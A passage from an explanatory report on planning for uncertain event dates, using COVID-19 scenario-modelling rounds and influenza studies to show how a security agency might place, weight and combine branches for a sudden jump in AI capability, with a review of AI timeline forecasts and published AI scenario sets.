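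Those two scenarios differ on both axes, so the gap of about 115,000 deaths cannot be attributed to the variant alone. The intervals also overlap so much that the upper end for the mildest scenario is far above the central figure for the worst. Much of that spread came from differences between the models. Lessler (2022), in *Round 13*, a presentation to the US government's vaccine advisers, reported that the variant brought larger and earlier peaks in most of the models but not in all of them. Changing the shape of the curve for fading immunity noticeably altered the projections, even when the median time stayed the same. The scenarios were easier to tell apart by their extremes. The worst scenario had 10 weeks out of 52 in which hospital admissions had more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the peak of the earlier Delta wave, and the mildest had none.

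The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub also used Round 13 to estimate when the United States would pass one million COVID-19 deaths. Without a new variant, the most likely time was June or early July 2022, and the middle half of the projections ran from 5 May to 14 November. Adding the variant made a much later date less plausible but barely changed the most likely one. This is probably largely because the Hub assumed the variant would start to spread in May, which left little time for it to cause deaths by June. If the Hub had assumed an arrival in March, the most likely date might well have moved.

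In Round 14, the Hub crossed a decision with an uncertainty by comparing an age-restricted booster campaign with a wider one, each with and without a new variant in autumn 2022. The wider campaign reduced hospital admissions by more than 15 per cent and deaths by 10 per cent over fifty weeks, whether or not the variant came. Without the variant, that meant 348,000 fewer admissions, with a 95 per cent interval from 759,000 fewer to 64,000 more. Boosters are unlikely to put more people in hospital, so the unfavourable end of the interval probably reflects noise in the comparison, which better pairing would reduce.

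Policymakers who saw these results prompted a follow-up on whether earlier boosters would help. In Round 15, the Hub combined early or late booster campaigns with either a new variant or none. The Day's *COVID forecast* reports projections of 1.3 million hospital admissions and 181,000 deaths over nine months with a new variant and a late campaign, compared with 700,000 and 111,000 with no variant and an early campaign. Matthew Daley, who advised the CDC's vaccine committee, thought that waiting for clinical data on the new boosters would delay the campaign to November or December. *Mortality Projections Spur CDC Booster Approval* reports his estimate, based on modelling he had seen, that the delay could lead to about 9,700 more deaths.

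Several new variants were already spreading by October 2022, so the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did not need to set an arrival date for a new variant in Round 16. Its scenarios combined different levels of booster uptake with variants that evaded either 25 or 50 per cent of existing protection against infection. The Hub told the modeling teams to assume that any variant it had not listed would have no significant effect.

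The Hub later replaced the single event with a rate. *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 18* (2024) describes six scenarios that combine three vaccination policies with variants that evade either 20 or 50 per cent of immunity each year. An annual rate resembles a change in slope more than a jump in level. It works well for a virus that changes often and in fairly small steps, but it would leave out the sudden change that an agency worried about one large step needs to plan for.

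### One date, with or without the variant

In Rounds 13, 14 and 15, the Hub varied whether a hypothetical variant arrived, but not when. Its European counterpart mostly did the same. The European specifications are in *scenarios.R*, where a variant arrives on 1 May 2022 or not at all in Round 0, and on 1 May 2023 or not at all in Round 4. In Round 3, every scenario had new variants appearing every nine months from 1 October 2022, and only their ability to evade immunity varied.

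Fixing the date has good practical advantages. Each additional scenario means more work for every modelling team, and simple designs encourage more teams to take part. A shared date also makes the models easier to compare. If the only question is whether a booster policy still works when a variant appears, one well-chosen date may be enough. Runge and colleagues describe the variant in Rounds 9 and 14 as a "stress test", which is roughly accurate.

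The choice of date nevertheless limits which measures the scenarios can assess. In Round 13 and in the European Rounds 0 and 4, the variant arrived about seven weeks after the start of the projections. In the European Round 3, the first variant arrived after less than three weeks. Any measure with a lead time of more than seven weeks would have come too late in every scenario that had a new variant, so these sets gave no information about the benefit of starting such a measure early.

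The organisers were more willing to vary dates that somebody controls. The European Round 1 compared boosters starting on 15 June with boosters starting on 15 September. The US Hub varied the timing of boosters in Round 15 and the timing of vaccination in Round 19. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* presents Round 19. Some official work does treat timing as an uncertainty. CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* lists the timing and size of the peak, and the emergence of variants, among the subjects of its seasonal outlooks.

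### Studies that move the arrival date

An earlier arrival can bring a lower peak, as a study of influenza in England found. In 2025 a new strain brought the period of fastest growth in cases at least seven weeks earlier than in any other season examined. In *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season*, Hay, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026) modelled an epidemic loosely matched to the 2022–23 season and varied its starting date. Moving the start from 10 September to 24 August reduced the peak to 79 per cent of its original height, and moving it to 1 August reduced it to 63 per cent. The total number infected hardly changed.

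The epidemics that started earlier had lower peaks because they lasted longer. More people had already caught the virus and recovered by the time winter came, and the autumn school holiday slowed its spread among children. Hay and colleagues also tried every starting date from 1 August to 1 November. They adjusted the model by hand instead of fitting it formally, so the exact percentages depend on their choices. The result is still a useful warning, since a planner who had tested only an early date, thinking it the worst case, would have prepared for too low a peak.

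How much the date matters can also depend on what arrives. Dyson, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Possible future waves of SARS-CoV-2 infection generated by variants of concern*, modelled England in May 2021, when the government was relaxing restrictions and vaccinating the population. In their model, a variant 50 per cent more transmissible than existing ones caused a larger wave than the previous January's if it arrived on 17 May. If it arrived late in the year, the outbreak was less than a third as large, because many more people were immune by then.

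Delay helped much less against a variant that spread no faster but cut protection from vaccines and earlier infection by a quarter. It infected about 60 per cent of the population if it arrived in May and about 50 per cent if it arrived in August. Anyone who had tested different dates with only the more transmissible variant would have greatly overestimated the value of delay.

Dyson and colleagues also let chance determine the arrival date in part of their study. Infected people enter the country at an average rate chosen by the modeller. Some infect nobody, while others start a growing chain of infections. The model records the date when 100 people have the variant, which differs from run to run. Choosing a rate therefore produces a range of dates, as it does with a hazard rate. A variant at least 30 per cent more transmissible than the existing ones had a better than 90 per cent chance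 of taking hold within a year, even if imported cases led to an onward infection only once every fifty days on average.

They then varied this rate and the date when a vaccine adapted to the variant became available. For a variant that partly evaded immunity, the vaccine's date mattered far more than the rate. If the vaccine arrived in August 2021 or later, nearly half of the population caught the variant. Dyson and colleagues put the vaccine's minimum lead time at about three months, with 60 days to grow the cells and 28 for quality checks. This is mildly encouraging for planners, who have more control over the date of the response than over the date of the threat.

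Hogan and colleagues spread the variant's takeover across October 2023 in every new-variant scenario, so their study cannot show what effect an earlier or later takeover would have.

Random dates work better in a computer simulation than in a committee, which can't discuss a thousand possible futures. An analyst can combine the two approaches by first simulating many dates to find where the consequences change, and then choosing a few for the planners to work through.

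### When the date itself matters

The date matters for a virus because conditions change while planners wait. School terms begin and end, the weather changes, and immunity rises through vaccination or fades. Someone planning for a jump in AI capability can also look for conditions that will change during the wait, and three stand out.

The first is the state of the defences. If hospitals are replacing old software and keeping offline copies of their records, the same jump will let attackers into fewer hospitals in year 3 than in year 1. If they are instead connecting more equipment to their networks, the later jump may do more damage.

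Growth in computing power is likely to make a later jump worse, because computing power limits how many copies of a system people can run at once. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year. At that pace, the company would be spending sixteen times as much after two years. A system that arrived in year 3 could therefore attack many more hospitals at the same time than an equally capable system in year 1.

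A later jump gives the agency more time to prepare, which always helps if the agency uses it. Together, these effects could make a late jump either more or less harmful than an early one. To find out which, the agency can place an identical jump in year 1 and in year 3, assume the same repair service in both, and compare the damage over the following six months. If the damage is about the same, the date matters only because it changes how long the agency has to prepare, and the analyst can use the same account of the aftermath for every branch. The example below makes that simplification.

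### Spacing the switch dates

Switch dates can all fall on the same side of a lead time even if they are evenly spaced. The agency's repair service takes twelve months to set up. If the switch dates were two, four and six months from now, the service would be late in every branch, and preparation would look useless. If they were three, four and five years from now, the agency would never see a reason to hurry. It is better to start by listing the lead times and the decision points, the dates when the agency can commit money or change course.

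The agency normally approves new spending once a year. If it approves the service today, the service will be ready at month 12. Waiting for the next yearly decision would delay it to month 24, and waiting for the one after that, to month 36. The consequences of a jump change at each of these points, so the agency puts one switch date in each 12-month interval. This gives three branches, with jumps in the middle of years 1, 2 and 3, and the agency adds a fourth with no jump within three years.

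| Branch | Switch date | Latest yearly decision that has the service ready in time | Months without the service if the agency approves it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Month 6 | None, already too late | 6 |
| Year 2 | Month 18 | Today | 0 |
| Year 3 | Month 30 | Month 12 | 0 |
| No jump | None within 36 months | No deadline | 0 |

Each branch is worth keeping because it implies a different deadline. If two switch dates led to the same deadline and much the same consequences, the agency could drop one branch.

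A mid-year switch date is convenient but accurate only under certain conditions. If a service with a lead time of *L* months starts today and the jump comes in month *d*, hospitals go without the service for *L* − *d* months, or for none if *d* is larger than *L*. With a lead time of twelve months, the gap falls steadily from twelve months if the jump comes at the start of year 1 to zero if it comes at the end. If the jump is equally likely at any time in that year, the average gap is six months, the same as in the mid-year branch.

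Now suppose the service took only six months to set up. The mid-year branch would show no gap, because the service would be ready on the day of the jump. The average gap over the year would still be one and a half months, because a jump in the first half of the year would come before the service was ready. The agency should then divide the year at month 6 and use switch dates at months 3 and 9. In general, a branch should not span a date at which the relationship between the timing of the jump and its consequences changes.

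Even in the original example, the mid-year branch leaves out the year's worst case, an eleven-month gap after a jump next month. The average is good enough if an eleven-month gap would be roughly twice as bad as a six-month one. But if hospitals could survive for six months but not for eleven, the agency needs an additional early date.

The set should always include a branch with no jump, however likely the planner thinks a jump is, because only that branch shows what the preparations would cost if the jump never came. The Hub's first round similarly included a scenario without any vaccination, although regulators had already approved a vaccine and factories were making it. Nobody expected that scenario to happen, but it gave the modellers a baseline. The agency's no-jump branch also includes jumps that come after the third year, so the planners should ask how much of the repair service would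 still be useful in year 4.

### How dates and sizes multiply the branches

Each switch date can be paired with several jump sizes. With *D* dates and *S* sizes, the set has *D* × *S* + 1 branches, since the no-jump branch needs no size. Three dates and two sizes give seven branches. If the agency also distinguished level jumps from slope changes, it would have thirteen branches, and comparing three possible actions in each would mean working out 39 cases. Most of the Hub's rounds had only four scenarios, even with several teams of professional modellers.

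Experimenters deal with this problem by running only some of the combinations, which they call a fractional design. In Round 11, the Hub was unsure about Omicron's severity, transmissibility and immune escape. Two levels of each would have required eight scenarios. The Hub paired low transmissibility with high immune escape, and high transmissibility with low immune escape, which left four. This pairing was sensible because either property can make cases rise quickly, and it is hard to tell from early case counts which one is responsible. Hay and colleagues had the same difficulty with influenza, where an earlier start could also explain the early rise.

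In Round 2, the Hub reduced the eight possible combinations of three policy measures to two, one with the most optimistic choice for each measure and one with the most pessimistic. The difference between them shows the combined effect of the measures, but not the effect of each one.

It is safer to drop a combination of date and jump size only when it could not change a decision. If existing staff could cope with a small jump in AI capability at any date, the agency can leave small jumps out altogether. It should keep a larger size if that would require a different kind of service, especially one with a longer lead time. Pairing an early date with a small jump and a late date with a large one, on the grounds that large advances take longer, would leave out a large early jump, which is the case the agency is least prepared for.

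A slope change may not need its own branch at first. If the pace of progress doubled at month 6, AI systems would be 12 months ahead of the old trend at month 18, when the year 2 branch reaches the same point in one step. The repair service would become urgently needed at about the same time in both cases. The difference would grow later, because by month 30 the doubled pace would put AI systems 24 months ahead, and the service might no longer be enough.

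The agency therefore begins with a single jump size. In each of its three jump branches, the best AI system that outsiders can use moves in one step to twelve months ahead of the trend on the practice networks. This is the smallest jump that meets the agency's definition, so a plan that fails in one of these branches would probably also fail against a larger jump on the same date.

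## Estimating when the jump will come and combining the branches

The agency has four branches: a jump in the middle of year 1, 2 or 3, or no jump within three years. It can work out the probability of each branch from one number, the chance that a jump comes in a given year if none has come before. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 20 per cent.

### From a yearly chance to branch probabilities

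The year 1 branch has a probability of 0.20. For the jump to come in year 2, year 1 must pass without one, so the year 2 branch has a probability of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. For year 3, the probability is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.128. The no-jump branch has the remaining probability, 0.80³ = 0.512. If the yearly chance of a jump is *p*, the probability that it comes in year *n* is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) × *p*.

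A yearly chance differs slightly from a hazard rate, which applies at every moment. A constant hazard rate *h* gives a yearly chance of 1 − e^(−*h*), so 20 per cent a year corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.223. At that rate, the jump comes on average 5.8 months into the year in which it happens, so the agency's mid-year switch dates are close enough.

| Yearly chance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | No jump |
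|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 72.9% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

When planners disagree about the yearly chance of a jump, their forecasts differ mostly on year 1 and on whether a jump will come at all. The probability of the year 3 branch hardly changes. No constant yearly chance can raise it above 15 per cent, because a higher yearly chance also makes the jump more likely to come before year 3.

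The chance of a jump in a given year, if none has come yet, can change over time. If growing investment raises it from 10 per cent in year 1 to 20 and then 30 per cent, the three jump branches get 10, 18 and 21.6 per cent. If it falls from 30 to 20 and then 10 per cent as the easy advances run out, the branches get 30, 14 and 5.6 per cent. The chance of no jump is 50.4 per cent in both cases. The agency therefore cannot decide whether to hurry just from knowing that a jump within three years is about as likely as not.

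### After a year without a jump

If year 1 passes without a jump, the agency drops the year 1 branch and divides the other probabilities by 0.80, the chance it had given to that outcome. The probability of a jump in year 2 rises from 0.16 to 0.20, of a jump in year 3 from 0.128 to 0.16, and of no jump from 0.512 to 0.64. If the agency was certain of its 20 per cent annual estimate, the chance of a jump in the coming year is the same as it was for year 1.

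But nobody can be certain of such a number. Suppose the agency thinks the true yearly chance is either 10 or 30 per cent and considers both equally likely. Its estimate for year 1 is still 20 per cent. A quiet year has a probability of 0.9 if the lower figure is right and 0.7 if the higher one is, so after one quiet year the agency's confidence in the lower figure rises from 50 to 56 per cent. Its estimate for the next year falls to 18.75 per cent. After five quiet years it would be 14.4 per cent. Quiet years therefore lower the estimate, but slowly. If the agency instead believes the chance is rising by ten points a year, it should be more worried after a quiet year than before it.

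### Counting past jumps

The most direct way to estimate a yearly chance is to count similar past events. Virologists have used this method, but their estimates differ. In May 2023 The Washington Post reported that experts had given the White House a rough consensus of 20 per cent for another outbreak on the scale of Omicron within two years. Trevor Bedford, who studies the evolution of viruses, put the chance at 40 per cent. Those figures correspond to 11 and 23 per cent a year.

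AI has far fewer jumps to count. Epoch AI's index is very uncertain before 2023, and in the four years since then it shows one clear jump, when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. That jump would have met the agency's twelve-month threshold had the agency applied it to Epoch's index. The initial step was worth about nine months of progress at the old pace, and the faster pace that followed added the remaining three months' worth within about two months.

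One event in four years gives an estimated hazard rate of 0.25 a year, or a 22 per cent chance a year. However, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than 1 per cent a year to about 75 per cent. The 22 per cent estimate is close to the agency's illustrative figure only by coincidence. The index also measures general capability, whereas the agency cares about break-ins.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

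With so few past events to go on, planners usually turn to opinion. The survey that gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task is now mainly of historical interest. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but AI researchers had answered it in the autumn of 2023. A year before that, the median had been 2060. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median for the full automation of labour moved by 48 years over the same period, and framing the same event differently in the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

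Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning such answers into a curve also takes judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to each respondent's three points and then combine the distributions. Estimates for the next three years may depend heavily on the fitting. If a researcher's earliest answer is a 10 per cent chance within ten years, a constant hazard rate implies 3 per cent within three years, but a rising one could imply a chance close to zero.

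The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, run from 20 April to 11 May. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Panel members estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. A system would qualify if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It would also have to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

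The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Multiplying the two figures gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050, not 50 per cent, and interpolating between the panel's answers puts the even-odds date at about 2057. The panel also gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039 if it happens before 2100, which becomes an overall chance of 20 per cent, or a little under 2 per cent a year until then. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

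Forecasting platforms tend to give earlier dates. Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus predict when a developer will announce a system that can pass a long conversational test, answer exam questions, write code and assemble a model car. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 they gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033. If "by" means by the start of the year, these figures imply a 9 to 10 per cent chance each year that AGI will arrive if it has not already. The article misstates the median of the 2023 survey as 2040, so its Metaculus figures may also be slightly off.

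80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict in one way and too loose in another. The definition includes a physical task, which could delay the date even if AI systems could already do remote jobs or help with research. But a system could also meet every condition without being able to work independently for long periods or come up with a new scientific idea. The forecasters are also self-selected and seem to be unusually interested in AI.

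Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the progress of the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated progress, though by less. Its median experts and superforecasters expected AI to manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR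 had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

This record is a good reason to take the earlier dates seriously, but the errors have a common cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and nearly everyone who doubted the faster pace would last made the same mistake repeatedly. If progress slowed soon, the same comparison in 2028 might favour the sceptics.

A planner can also ask narrower questions. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. The institute later asked its larger panel about AI's contribution to AI research (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). These questions address the cause of a possible jump more directly than any definition of AGI does.

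AI systems can now answer such questions too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. On conditional questions, they did much worse in a test about a year earlier, and experts still rank them below top superforecasters.

### Models of AI timelines

The AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly publishes timelines, builds explicit models and then adjusts the results using judgement. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

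*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple model of when an Automated Coder will arrive. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that *u* was 2 in August 2026, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to *u* = 20. On these estimates, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

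The date is very sensitive to the starting speed-up, which nobody knows well. METR's study of programmers found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4 times in an internal survey. Starting from 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.04 delays it to the spring of 2030.

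The three forecasters also gave dates based on all their evidence, assuming that AI companies go as fast as they can. The last column below shows the average yearly chances implied by those dates for three periods: until the 10 per cent date, from then to the median, and from the median to the 90 per cent date.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Yearly chance in each period |
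|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 22%, 51%, 49% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 22%, 25%, 7% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 12%, 20%, 4% |

In Halstead's and Lifland's forecasts, the yearly chance of an Automated Coder arriving falls steeply after the median. A forecaster would expect this if several years without one would suggest an unnoticed obstacle. The agency reasons the same way after a quiet year, but the reasoning matters more here because the forecasters are unsure whether the yearly chance is very high or very low.

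The forecast dates have also moved quickly. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027.

The latest revision is larger still and concerns a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

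METR's investigation of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that AI's own contribution now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

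Several of the methods rely on information about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The filtered model also has a weakness, since it keeps only futures to which it had assigned a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Still, their change of view deserves more weight than another round of opinions about AGI, because it was a response to a measurement of the process that would cause a jump.

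None of these forecasts gives a date for the agency's event, a twelve-month advance on its practice networks. An automated researcher might lead to such an advance, but so might something less dramatic. The agency can make the link explicit with three estimates. Suppose it gives a 40 per cent chance to an automated researcher within a year. If one arrives, it puts the chance of the jump in the same year at 50 per cent, and otherwise at 10 per cent. The overall chance of a jump is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. People who disagree with the result can see which of the three numbers they dispute. The agency keeps 20 per cent for its example, but should repeat its calculations with 50 per cent, because recent forecasts have often predicted slower progress than occurred.

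### Dates that depend on what people do

The yearly chance of a jump partly depends on people's choices, so a planner who can influence those choices should not treat it as fixed. Holleran, Martonosi and Veatch (2023), in *International Vaccine Allocation*, model a group of countries that produces a vaccine and must decide how much to give away during a pandemic. In their model, the date when a new variant appears depends on infections, whereas simpler models have the variant present from the start or introduce it on a fixed date.

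Each day, the model adds the number of infectious unvaccinated people in the countries that receive donated vaccine to a running total. A more contagious variant appears when the total reaches a threshold. The threshold is random because the variant needs several mutations in succession, and each takes a random amount of infection. Donating vaccine slows the growth of the total and so delays the variant, but nobody knows the exact date in advance.

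In a scenario based mostly on COVID-19 values, the variant arrives around day 49 if the producers vaccinate their own people first and around day 165 if they vaccinate them last. Deaths among the producers' own people are almost the same in both cases, at 415 and 418 per 100,000 respectively. The best policy the researchers found is to donate for about five weeks, vaccinate at home for six, and then donate again. The variant then arrives around day 94, deaths at home fall to 402 per 100,000, and total deaths are a fifth lower than when the producers vaccinate at home first.

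The benefit depends on where the variant can arise. *To Give or Not To Give?* (Holleran, Martonosi and Veatch, 2023) uses a simpler version with a fixed threshold. If only infections in the receiving country count toward the threshold, donating first delays the variant from day 42 to day 99. If infections everywhere count, and the threshold is doubled to allow for the larger population, the variant arrives around day 43 under either policy, and donating first raises deaths at home from 467 to 602 per 100,000. Holleran and colleagues exclude infections in the producing countries partly because they know of no source for the relative risk, so the case for donating in the country's own interest depends on an unmeasured quantity.

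The chance of a jump in AI capability might similarly depend on research effort. Suppose that the hazard rate is proportional to effort, and that current effort gives a 20 per cent chance of a jump each year. Halving effort would reduce the yearly chance to 10.6 per cent and raise the probability of three years without a jump from 51 to 72 per cent. If effort instead doubled every year, that probability would fall to 21 per cent. Nobody has shown that jumps depend on effort this closely. A rule that slowed one company might also do little if the jump could come from any of several others, just as donations achieve little when the variant can arise anywhere.

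If the jump requires several breakthroughs in succession, it is also less likely to come early than a jump that requires only one and has the same average wait. With an average wait of five years, the chance of a jump in the first year is 18 per cent if it needs one breakthrough, but only 2 per cent if it needs three in a row. Within five years the chances are much closer, at 63 and 58 per cent. Someone who knows that two of the three breakthroughs have already happened should be far more worried than the original five-year average suggests.

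Astral Codex Ten describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts. Planners usually want to know what a decision would cause, but these forecasts also reflect the circumstances in which the decision would be made. Suppose governments restrict AI research only when a jump looks close. Forecasters asked to assume restrictions will then rightly expect an early jump, even if the restrictions delay it. A planner who took their answer at face value would conclude that regulation speeds up AI.

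The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for a pause, and a pause would not prove them wrong, since they forecast what would happen without one. But the agency's own estimate must include the chance of a slowdown. If it gave the milestone a 70 per cent chance without a slowdown, and thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent it, its estimate would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent.

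### Combining the branches

Once the agency has probabilities, it can combine its branches, but it needs to be careful about what it averages. On Epoch AI's index, the best score is 174 and the trend is 14 points a year. If the jump is a slope change that doubles the pace, the year 1 branch has six months at the old pace and thirty at the new one, and ends at 174 + 7 + 70 = 251. The table shows all four branches for this case and for a jump that is a single step of 14 points, equal to twelve months of progress on the old trend.

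| Branch | Probability | Index after three years if the pace doubles | Index after three years with one 14-point step | Months after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.20 | 251 | 230 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 0.16 | 237 | 230 | 18 |
| Year 3 | 0.128 | 223 | 230 | 6 |
| No jump | 0.512 | 216 | 216 | 0 |
| Weighted mean | | 227.3 | 222.8 | 9.6 |

No branch ends at the weighted mean of 227.3, partly because the agency chose only three jump dates. A jump around month 26 would end there. The path of the mean is more misleading than its endpoint. The average pace rises from 14 points a year to 16.8, 19.0 and finally 20.8, which looks like a gradual acceleration, but in every branch with a jump the pace doubles at once from 14 to 28.

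Todd made a mistake of this kind in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the earlier trend. His forecasts were often halfway between the two. For example, he expected AI to score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025. Such a forecast can be a reasonable estimate of the average score, but it matched neither of the futures he was considering.

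With a single step, all three branches with a jump end at 230, so the agency can tell from the final score whether a jump occurred but not when. For its hospitals, 30 months of exposure to stronger attackers is very different from 6 months. The agency should therefore record how long each branch spends after the jump as well as its final score.

The correct way to combine branches is with a mixture, which weights each branch's whole probability distribution instead of its central value. The chance that the index exceeds some level *x* is each branch's probability times the chance of exceeding *x* in that branch, summed over all the branches. Suppose the pace doubles at the jump, and that ordinary variation gives each branch's final score a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of a score above 240 is then 99 per cent in the year 1 branch, 27 per cent in the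 year 2 branch and almost zero in the others. Weighting these by the branch probabilities gives 24 per cent. An analyst who put the same 5-point spread around the overall mean of 227.3 would get 0.6 per cent and might reasonably ignore the danger.

Epidemic modellers face this problem when they combine models as well as when they combine branches. If models project the same peak in different weeks, averaging their projections gives a lower peak. The influenza modellers therefore project the size and timing of the peak separately. AI planners could similarly report the chance of a jump within three years, the distribution of its date, and the score some fixed time after it.

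### Whether to attach probabilities at all

Many scenario planners would object to most of these calculations. Climate scientists have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, argued in *Nature* the following year that policymakers need probabilities to judge risks and will invent their own if experts don't provide them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that emissions depend on human choices, and that the probabilities scientists use for natural systems don't apply to choices people haven't made yet.

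Later experience gave Schneider's worry some support. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* in 2020 that many people had come to treat RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway, as the expected result of doing nothing, although its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. The newest climate scenarios still come without probabilities.

Sarma and colleagues make a practical case for the same restraint in AI. Governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or a large terrorist attack without first agreeing how likely either is. Experts with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, reach very different conclusions about AI, so waiting for an agreed probability could mean waiting until after the jump. Planners can also use a low probability as an excuse to drop a branch that would be disastrous. Sarma and colleagues still think that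 trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value for near-term decisions.

Budget decisions imply probabilities even when a plan leaves them out. The agency can't pay for every preparation, and starting the repair service today makes sense only if an early jump is likely enough to justify the cost. If the agency avoids probabilities by treating its four branches equally, it has in effect chosen a 75 per cent chance of a jump within three years, and simply adding another branch would change that figure. Unstated weights are no less subjective than stated ones, and other people can't challenge them.

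A probability also has to apply to a range of futures rather than to one detailed story. The chance that a jump comes in exactly month 6, with everything else as the scenario describes, is close to zero. The agency's 20 per cent is the probability that a jump comes at any time in year 1, and the month 6 branch represents all of those possible jumps. Much of the resistance to scenario probabilities comes from people who write detailed stories, and they are right that a probability attached to a single story means little.

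The objection about human choice is strongest for the people who make the choice. The security agency can't control AI developers, so it can reasonably put a probability on what they will do, as it would for a storm. A government deciding whether to restrict AI research should compare the distribution of jump dates under each policy, because a probability for its own decision wouldn't help it decide.

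## How published AI scenarios treat the date of a jump

Governments and research groups have published several sets of AI scenarios, so the agency could borrow one instead of writing its own. Because its main decision is when to start the repair service, it needs a set in which the same jump comes early in one scenario and late in another, but most published sets give the jump only one date.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five stories about the world in 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four paths for AI progress. *The future of AI* (July 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, tells five stories with two endings each. *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) tells one story with specific dates, which splits near its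 end.

Two sets of scenarios come from economists. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) compares a world where AGI arrives in five years with one where it takes twenty. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked experts what would happen to the US economy after slow, moderate or rapid AI progress.

| Scenario set | What changes | When | Largest change | Is the date varied? | Probabilities | Intended use |
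|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Pace of AI progress and five other factors | Slows after 2028 or takes off from 2029 | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | No | None | Testing UK policies |
| Centre for Future Generations | Automation of AI research, and how many developers lead | 2026 to 2029, depending on the story | Superintelligence | Only along with the rest of the story | None | Testing policies |
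| AI 2027 | AI takes over programming, then AI research | From March 2027 | Superintelligence | No | None for the story | Showing how a rapid takeoff might unfold |
| Korinek | Arrival of AGI | In 5 years, in 20 years, or neither | AI can do all human work | Yes | More than 10% each | Economic policy |
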